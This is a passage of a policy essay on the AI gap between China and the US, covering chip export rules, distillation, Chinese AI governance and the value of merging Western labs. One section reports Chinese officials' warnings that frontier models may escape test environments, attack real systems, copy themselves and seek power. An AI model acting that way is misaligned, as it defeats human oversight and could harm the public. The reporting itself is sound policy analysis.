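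The institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the figures compare the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The simulated network had no defenders. None of this seems likely to explain a difference of 44 percentage points on ExploitBench, but that difference can't be converted into a lag in months.

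The leaderboard and the government tests can both be accurate because they measure different skills. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or work as an agent and none tested cyber skills. scaling01 also found no serious mathematics test among them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

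On the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which leans heavily towards agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 put K3 only about a month and a half behind. The gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score that scaling01 calculated from a wider mix of tests. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that this score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3 was therefore a very good coding model, but its overall ability was about what people should have expected from China by July.

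The projected gap was longer. Based on the trend for all Chinese models, scaling01 expected one to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it. Moonshot's models had improved faster, and their trend implied that one would match it in December 2026, about eight and a half months after the launch.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the autumn estimates

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on October 23, after giving K3 much more training without changing its architecture. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts its score at 55 points, 11 more than K3 and three fewer than the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

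By early December the gap on the same index was wider. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives K3.1 Pro 46 or 47 points, 11 or 12 behind the leading closed models. A finished model doesn't get worse in six weeks, so Artificial Analysis probably changed its tests, and newer American models may account for some of the wider gap. The three-point gap from October is therefore not very reliable.

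EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro matched an unnamed American model within 93 days on the Progress Index, a separate measure that tracks gains across model releases. On the same index, Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, took 177 days to match Fable 5. The two comparisons use different target models, but Amazon's result shows that a large American company can also be several months behind the leaders.

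The cyber results from July may be out of date too. In Moonshot's own test on recently discovered software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and the open-weight version of K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%, even though Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from its training data. These scores don't show how much of the gap is left, because there are no scores for the best American models on the same test.

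| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
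| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Time for China to reach Mythos Preview, ECI | 8.6 to 11 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and an unnamed US model, Progress Index | Up to 93 days |

Estimates of the gap differ mostly because they measure different things. The best Chinese models seem to be one to three months behind on everyday coding and office work, and about four to seven months behind on broad measures of ability. China will probably need longer than that to reach today's best American models, and longer still to reach the unreleased ones. Six months is a reasonable single estimate of how long ago the best American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now, but it could easily be wrong by two or three months.

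### Chips and export controls

Chinese developers are mainly short of advanced chips and memory, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian studies Chinese AI at GovAI, a research organisation.

A follower can do a lot with less compute, though. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI considered the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. OpenAI probably used about 16 times as many for GPT-5, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. GPT-5 had come out three months earlier and scored only five points higher on the ECI. But researchers also need chips to try out new ideas, and a company with more chips can run more copies of a finished model, which would matter a great deal once AI systems were doing the research.

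American policy on chip exports has gone back and forth. Nvidia has needed a licence to ship its H100 chips to China since 2022. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls from the last days of the Biden administration. JD Supra reports that on December 8, 2025, Trump announced he would allow sales of the more capable H200 to China if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. Under the resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, officials review each application instead of presuming they will refuse it. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

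Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. But a Chinese developer could rent a Malaysian data centre's chips over the internet without importing anything. Smuggling is another route. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

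BIS moved to restrict the renting of US AI chips abroad with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s can provide. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

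A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40% of its theoretical speed would need more than five months to repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, and K3 is much larger. If BIS enforces the limit, Chinese companies could still rent enough chips to experiment or adapt existing models, but not enough to train a new flagship model in one place.

The rule will hurt some developers more than others. Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027, a year after K3, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot's major releases have usually been six months apart. Z.ai might delay GLM-5.5, which was due in November, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

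Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can run reliably through long training runs (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to American restrictions over time. Almost all the estimates above describe models that Chinese companies trained before the November rule, so they don't reflect its effects.

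### Distillation and open publication

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, has probably helped China keep up, because it is much cheaper than working out how to produce equally good answers from scratch. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can improve its architecture and also distill other companies' models.

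The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did so much worse in the cyber tests. One possible reason is that American companies put safeguards on dangerous cyber work, so a model trained on their products' answers would see few good examples of it.

A developer that relies on distillation needs access to better models, which American companies can restrict. According to The Business Times, stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, and Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta instead. Chan expects the safeguards to affect smaller updates first, and the limits on renting to matter more for new flagship models.

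Open publication also helps China, because Chinese developers can study and build on one another's models. But American companies can download the same models while keeping their own best ones closed, so among the leading developers, openness probably helps the Americans at least as much. China may also publish less in future. Inc. Russia reports that since October 16, 2026, China has required registration for exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models.

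### Talent, electricity and money

China trains huge numbers of scientists and engineers, and several well-known researchers have gone back there from the United States, but most Chinese researchers in America have stayed. According to Qian, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of compute leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. The United States therefore shares in the benefit of China's talent, as long as these researchers still want to live there.

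Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States, though industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Plentiful power makes it easier to run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. This advantage could become much more important if Huawei learned to make good chips in large numbers while American data centres were still waiting for power.

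Stanford's *AI Index* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China, and what established companies such as Alibaba and Google spend on AI from their own revenue. A dollar also buys more work in China because wages are lower. The real difference in resources is probably much smaller than 23 to 1, though still large.

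### A lead without a merger

Several competing American companies have so far kept a lead over China without merging, and the leader among them has changed repeatedly. By Epoch's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, OpenAI narrowly retook the lead in December, and by June 2026 Anthropic had the best public model. The margins were often too small to be certain which company led, but the American lead clearly didn't depend on any one of them. In July, however, scaling01 found that Google had fallen behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index.

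Competition doesn't fully explain the American lead, because American companies also had more money and China had trouble buying chips. The lead is also short and seems to have shrunk between 2025 and the summer of 2026. But the measures that now seem most likely to lengthen it are a Commerce Department rule and safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic run separately, and neither required the companies to combine.

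## Is China pursuing AGI through one national programme?

The Chinese government wants China to lead the world in AI, and several Chinese companies want to build AGI. But as of December 2026, Beijing has not publicly made AGI a national target, and the companies that might build it still compete with one another. Whether Beijing wants AGI is a separate question from whether it runs a single national programme. It could want AGI badly and still leave the work to rival firms, or it could run such a programme for something else, such as better chips.

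### What the government wants from AI

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In October 2018 Xi Jinping called on China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", a line quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

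The Chinese government's targets for AI are mostly economic. *Full Stack* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a plan for AI to become a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Chinese leaders also want AI to strengthen the military, but RAND found that discussion in Beijing was less abstract than in Washington and concentrated on industrial uses.

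In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", its policy of spreading AI through the economy. It discussed the policy again on October 16, 2026, and concluded that practical applications should drive technical innovation, according to *中国国常会* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, set a goal of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, count more than 56,000 smart factories and want to start with dangerous or exhausting work such as mining and disaster rescue, according to IT Home's *国家发改委*. The economist Diana Choyleva, in *China is betting on spreading AI*, gives the example of a robot that vaccinates pigs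 in Hebei with a 93.3% success rate.

Kyle Chan set out the best-known version of this view in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, published as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. He thinks Chinese policymakers and most of the industry are running several races at once: to make models more efficient, to get people to use them, and to build AI into physical machines. He wrote that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered.

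The two causes Chan gives, Beijing's priorities and shortages of compute and capital, have different implications. A company that can't buy enough chips will work on efficiency whatever it thinks of AGI, so its behaviour now is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips. China is pushing aggressively for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, according to Chan, and Choyleva reports that a state-backed company began producing the country's first home-grown immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, in July 2026.

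Beijing has also paid attention to basic research. In October 2026 the Communist Party and the cabinet issued guidelines calling for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*.

### What the companies want

Company leaders talk about AGI much more openly. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI will then surpass human intelligence and improve itself (AI Snack Bytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*). DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and Zhipu plans to fund its own attempt through a stock-market listing in China (Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*).

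Some Chinese companies also talk about AI that improves AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu seems to be an exception.

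Such statements help companies recruit staff and raise money, so they may overstate what the companies are doing. In September 2026, Alibaba announced a plan to develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Carrying out that plan would be better evidence, because training models that large would take a great deal of scarce compute.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) recalls that experts long insisted that neither China's government nor its labs believed in AGI. That is no longer true of the labs, though it may still be true of much of the government. The Wire China found that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that it was unclear whether top leaders wanted it.

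### Official concern about losing control

During 2026 Chinese officials began to speak more openly about AI escaping human control. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that in May the cyberspace regulator, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting and stopping bad behaviour. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, warned about frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later the authorities released version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). The framework covers the possibility that advanced AI could obtain resources, copy itself and seek power.

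On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, a senior NDRC official, said the agency was speeding up legislation to govern AI models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* has the fullest account. The agency plans safety standards and ethical guidelines, and it expects developers to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. Companies will get a transition period and room to experiment under supervision. Wang also promised continued support for open AI in the five-year plan that runs to 2030. The agency also wants a basic, comprehensive AI law, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*.

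This was less of a turning point than it might seem, because a vice minister of justice had already promised in May to speed up AI legislation (Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026)). A law covering the whole life of a model would still give the state a reason to inspect systems before release, and it could use those inspections to improve safety or to control the companies more closely.

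On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan warned that frontier models "already show signs of escaping human constraints", and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website published the passage again on November 27.

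The warning about an intelligence explosion takes up one sentence of a long essay, after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence. Most of the essay is about gaps between rich and poor countries, slow international rule-making and unilateral export controls. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. He suggests that countries first cooperate on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Those projects might build trust, but they would do little about an intelligence explosion.

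Some readers think the essay gives only the journal's own view. Even if it reflects the leadership's thinking, it doesn't show whether China will race. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to be careful, but also to want to reach it first. American companies have issued similar warnings for years while building ever more powerful models.

### Companies with different businesses

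China's leading AI developers follow different strategies rather than working as parts of one programme. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes four of these strategies. ByteDance keeps its Doubao chatbot closed and competes for Chinese consumers, more than 100 million of whom use it every day. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud business. DeepSeek publishes its models to attract researchers, while Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue by setting up AI for other companies.

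If Beijing's main aim were to reach AGI quickly, it would be odd to let Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which are all short of chips, train separate flagship models. All three had released large new models by September 2026. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) notes in *从技术变革到全球治理* that they charge a fraction of what American developers charge for comparable closed models. Moonshot publishes the weights of its model, Kimi K3, and also sells access to it. According to Choyleva, demand nearly exhausted Moonshot's computing capacity within 48 hours of the launch.

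Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes Chinese AI innovation as driven by state planning, but RAND attributes most of the industry's growth to private companies. Both are partly right, because the state strongly influences infrastructure and where companies apply AI, while the companies mostly choose which models to build.

Zhou sees state control growing in America. He points out that the US Treasury secretary has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle the government would choose. Someone in Beijing could therefore also find evidence to argue that Washington is centralising.

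### What the state can control

Beijing offers a lot of money for AI, but spreads it across many companies, often through local governments that compete with each other. RAND lists an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups and state-backed laboratories in several cities. Amadori and colleagues cite a 1-trillion-yuan investment plan announced by the state-owned Bank of China. American Affairs adds vouchers for computing time and rules that require public bodies to buy certain products. In the October guidelines, the party and cabinet warned officials against "blind investment" and "swarm-like" rushes into new sectors, which suggests that Beijing has trouble coordinating its own spending.

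The state also influences who gets chips and where they go. Osaji (2026) explains in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that the state is building a national network to pool computing from public and private data centres, and that its latest five-year plan centralises decisions about where to build new ones. In May 2026 an NDRC spokesman said the agency was guiding Chinese developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips (etnet). State control hasn't always made good use of the chips, though, and RAND calls their allocation to companies inefficient.

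Officials can also restrict travel and deals. Reuters has reported that China told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a security review led by the NDRC forced the companies to reverse the deal, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

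The export registration that began on October 16 goes further. It comes with draft rules on 23 AI technologies, which would require licences to export the core technology of the most powerful models. ChinaTalk puts the thresholds at 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, pass the parameter threshold. Technology already published by companies is exempt, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports could get automatic licences. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is using the registrations to gather data before it decides what to license. Beijing would need much the same data to plan a merger.

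The party has other ways to influence companies. Developers need licences and must follow strict rules on content, and Chinese company law requires firms to support the work of party organisations inside them. These powers let the party monitor companies closely and stop what they are doing, but they aren't evidence that party officials choose research goals or make rivals share their methods.

### The merger in AI 2027

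In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China brings its developers together in one national effort. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), which provides the scenario's compute figures, estimates that China used about 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024 but devoted only a fifth of that to AGI, or about 3% of the world total. OpenAI alone had about 5% and Anthropic 4%.

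Dean expected the world to have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2027, with around 12% of it in China. The first row below shows how much computing power China would devote to AGI if it still used only a fifth of its total for that purpose.

| End of 2027, on Dean's forecast | Share of world AI compute | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| China, with a fifth of its compute on AGI | 2.4% | 2.4 million |
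| China, with all its compute in one effort | 12% | 12 million |
| One of the two or three largest American developers | 15–20% | 15–20 million |

A complete merger would therefore multiply the compute China uses for AGI by five, and still leave it with less than one leading American company has. That would be a large gain for a country now a few months behind, but it wouldn't put China ahead by itself.

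Putting every chip into AGI would also take compute away from chatbots, recommendation systems and the factory software that AI Plus promotes, which use the other four-fifths. Beijing would have to give up much of its present policy, so a real merger would probably be smaller than the one in the scenario.

### How quickly could Beijing centralise?

Beijing could issue the orders very quickly. The export registration took effect the day the Commerce Ministry announced it, and the party and cabinet already have a name, the "new nationwide system", for mobilising the country behind important technologies. Companies could start sharing algorithms within weeks, especially since several already publish a lot. Moving a few hundred researchers to one site might take months.

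Pooling the chips would be harder. They are spread across many data centres, and software written for Nvidia chips needs changes before it runs well on Huawei's. Some are outside China. On Dean's figures, foreign owners held about a third of the compute China used in late 2024, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, although smugglers may have brought some of those chips into China. The Chinese government can't simply order a Malaysian data centre to join a national project, and the American rule of November 2026 limits what Chinese companies can rent there.

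As a rough guess, China could have a working joint research programme within six months, but would need a year or more to train a model on most of the country's best chips. Both would take less time if China has already made preparations that outsiders haven't noticed, and more if the companies resist or there is more trouble with Huawei's chips.

### Who built the story of a Chinese sprint?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies (quoted in Amadori et al.).

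Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how the technology industry used the story, and one of them summarises the evidence in Transformer. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Scale AI and Palantir cited China when pushing for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In roughly the same period, Scale won a $249 million deal and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war".

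Others had wider aims. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for tighter export controls to stop China from building powerful AI first. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

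This evidence explains why the story spread and gives a reason to check the claims of those who profit from it, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Some of the people named sincerely believe them, as Transformer acknowledges, and the Pentagon might have bought much of the same software without lobbying. The fear also began with a real Chinese plan. China has its own interest in dismissing the threat. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, published in the state-run Global Times, accuses "certain forces in Washington" of hyping the threat to justify chip controls.

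China's official plans are the better evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because they give far more space to factories than to AGI. Relatedly, Qian thinks American fears often come from mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements.

### Why China's present aims may not be reassuring

China could hide its intentions, and they could also change quickly, as the US government's did. Key officials in the Biden administration became much more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and keeping China from developing AGI first soon became a central aim of their policy. Chinese leaders could similarly change their minds after a breakthrough in either country.

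China's capabilities would matter even if its aims stayed the same. If Alibaba built AGI to sell cloud services, the Chinese military could probably use it soon afterwards. Choyleva argues that frontier progress and wide adoption reinforce each other, so a country focused mostly on adoption may still stay close to the frontier. The American lead is short enough to make this a serious worry.

This is a good reason for the West to protect its models and watch China closely. It is a weaker reason to reorganise the whole industry now, because China wouldn't immediately have more chips if Beijing changed its mind. Treating a possible race as a real one is also risky. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

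### What would show a national AGI project?

Speeches about AGI, larger subsidies and travel restrictions would be weak evidence of a single national AGI programme, since a government that only wanted a strong AI industry might use all three. An official budget or a senior party body with AGI as its stated goal would be much stronger evidence, but Beijing might keep both secret.

Chips and people would be harder to hide. If Beijing were merging China's AI developers, leading researchers from several companies would probably stop publishing at about the same time, and some would move to the same place. Companies that now compete would share code or drop their own flagship models. One operator would collect chips that ByteDance, Alibaba and others had ordered for themselves, and would need a very large, reliable power supply. Another clue would be a training run far larger than the largest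 known Chinese runs, which used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, though one rich company might manage that alone.

No single sign would be enough to show that China has one national programme. Chinese companies might stop releasing open-weight models, for example, because of the new export rules or to make more money. Several of these changes within a few months would be much more convincing, especially if chips moved from one company to another.

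Moonshot and Zhipu may have to delay their next flagship models because they lack computing power, which suggests that China is not pursuing AGI through one national programme. If Beijing had already pooled the country's chips, it could have given them to one of the two companies and told the other to help.

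## Would one Western project move faster than several?

The third premise of the case for consolidation is that a pooled Western effort would be faster or more secure than separate companies. A single project would have far more chips than any one American company has now, and its researchers could use discoveries that the companies hide from each other. It might still be slower than the best of those companies, because merging rivals is disruptive and a bigger organisation isn't always better run.

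### The case for pooling

Several American companies spend billions of dollars training models of similar ability. If they combined their chips, they could train one much larger model. They could also stop repeating one another's experiments. A company that finds a promising idea doesn't work has no reason to tell its competitors, who may then spend weeks learning the same thing.

The companies think their secrets are valuable. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's report to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT Home's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If he is right, a merged project could progress quickly just by using Anthropic's methods on Google's and OpenAI's chips.

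A government project could also get chips and electricity before other buyers, although Washington could give separate companies the same priority.

### What a national project could buy

The best-known estimate of how large such a project could get is Epoch AI's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). It assumes that the US government starts the project, takes over the private sector's AI chips, and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share was 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, which would be about $122 billion a year today, and about 0.8% for Apollo, or $244 billion.

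Berg and Ho used the larger sum and assumed that the government would spend it every year for three years. They assumed that 80% would go on hardware, and that a dollar would buy 30% more computing power each year. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs. The project would run all its chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the speed. The size of the training run would then be:

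0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

They made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest training run as of mid-2025, and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

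The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find it, because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. But much of the new gas-fired capacity was already meant for data centres, and power stations of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. The project would therefore mostly be taking electricity that other data centres had expected to use.

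The estimate is generous in other ways, as Berg and Ho acknowledge. They ignored the higher prices that such a large buyer would cause. A war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons for starting a national project, could cut off the supply of chips. Researchers also need time for medium-sized test runs before a very large one, and money can't fully replace that time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more work than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. No national project has started, so one that began in 2027 and spent the money over three years wouldn't finish spending it until the end of 2029.

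Berg and Ho projected that private spending on American AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year, so $244 billion a year was close to what companies were already on course to spend. Most of the gain in their estimate therefore comes from putting the chips in one project, not from the government's money. They calculated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which is about a year's growth in the size of training runs. Measured against AI progress as a whole, which also includes better algorithms, that increase is worth about six months at the twentyfold annual growth in effective compute used earlier.

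### Would public money still add much?

Private spending has grown a lot since Berg and Ho wrote. Capital spending by large American technology companies is forecast to exceed $650 billion in 2026, 2.7 times an Apollo-sized budget and more than five times a Manhattan-sized one. Some of that money pays for ordinary cloud computing and for buildings in other countries, so it isn't all available for AGI. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), and four of OpenAI's computing contracts total about $710 billion over several years, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026).

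If chipmakers can already sell nearly everything they make, another $244 billion would mostly raise prices or move chips from one buyer to another. The same money would make a much bigger difference to a single developer. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and half a year of Apollo-sized funding would be almost 14 times that. The government could therefore easily decide which American developer had the most chips, but quickly increasing the total number of chips would be much harder.

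Public money would matter more if private money ran out, and investors have become more nervous. Világgazdaság reports that the extra interest they demand for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose by 5.57 percentage points in three months, while for Oracle it rose by 1.78 points. OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. The US government can borrow more cheaply than any of these companies, so it could keep construction going through a financial panic. But it could do this with loans or guarantees, without merging the companies.

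### How many months is a merger worth?

Suppose three American developers have equal amounts of compute and equally good methods, and they merge. The new project has three times as much compute as any of them had the day before. If effective compute normally grows twentyfold a year, the time it would have taken one company to triple its effective compute is

ln 3 / ln 20 ≈ 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months.

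Two equal developers would gain 2.8 months by merging, and five would gain 6.4. The gain is smaller if the developers are unequal, because the merged project should be compared with the company that would otherwise have led. If that company already had half the chips, adding everyone else's would only double its compute.

This is a one-off gain. In the year after the merger, the project's effective compute would grow twentyfold, but the leading company's would have grown just as much without a merger. The project would therefore stay 4.4 months ahead of where that company would have been. Its lead could grow only if the merger also made it progress faster.

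Even a one-off gain would be large compared with the lead over China, which is probably about six months. Adding 4.4 months would bring it to more than ten, if China neither responded nor copied the new project's work. But China does copy American work, and stopping that might widen the lead more than a merger would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow the United States so closely. This following, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", includes distillation and spying, but also reading researchers' blog posts and using methods that American companies have already shown to work.

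No government could stop all of that. But drafting as a whole seems to save China about seven months, compared with the 4.4 months the West would save by merging three equal companies. Some of the merged project's gains would also leak to China in the same way.

Pooling discoveries could add to the 4.4 months. Suppose each of the three companies has a secret method that makes training 50% more efficient, and that the methods work together. The merged project would have two methods that the leading company lacked, which would multiply its effective compute by 1.5², or 2.25. That is worth a little over three months. The 50% figure is invented, and in practice some secrets would be incompatible or duplicates, but the benefit could be comparable to the benefit of pooling chips. It would also be a one-off, since the companies can only share their existing secrets once.

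The 4.4 months would shrink if AI progress sped up. At 1.9 times the normal pace, which is roughly what METR measured at Anthropic, a company would triple its effective compute by itself in 2.3 months. A Chinese developer still moving at the normal pace would need the full 4.4 months to make up the difference, so the merger would still help against it. But if the merger delayed work by a few months, the West would lose about twice as much progress as it would at the normal pace.

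### Algorithms, chips and Kaplan's statement

A paper by Anthropic's chief science officer offers evidence for both sides. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 4, 2026) says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities, but that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Progress in algorithms makes a huge national training run look less necessary. Anthropic says it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a quarter of the estimated size of Grok 3, the largest model Berg and Ho knew of in mid-2025, and about 2,000 times smaller than the run they imagined. Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the claim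 covers only "most" of the models and guesses that Mythos and Fable used more.

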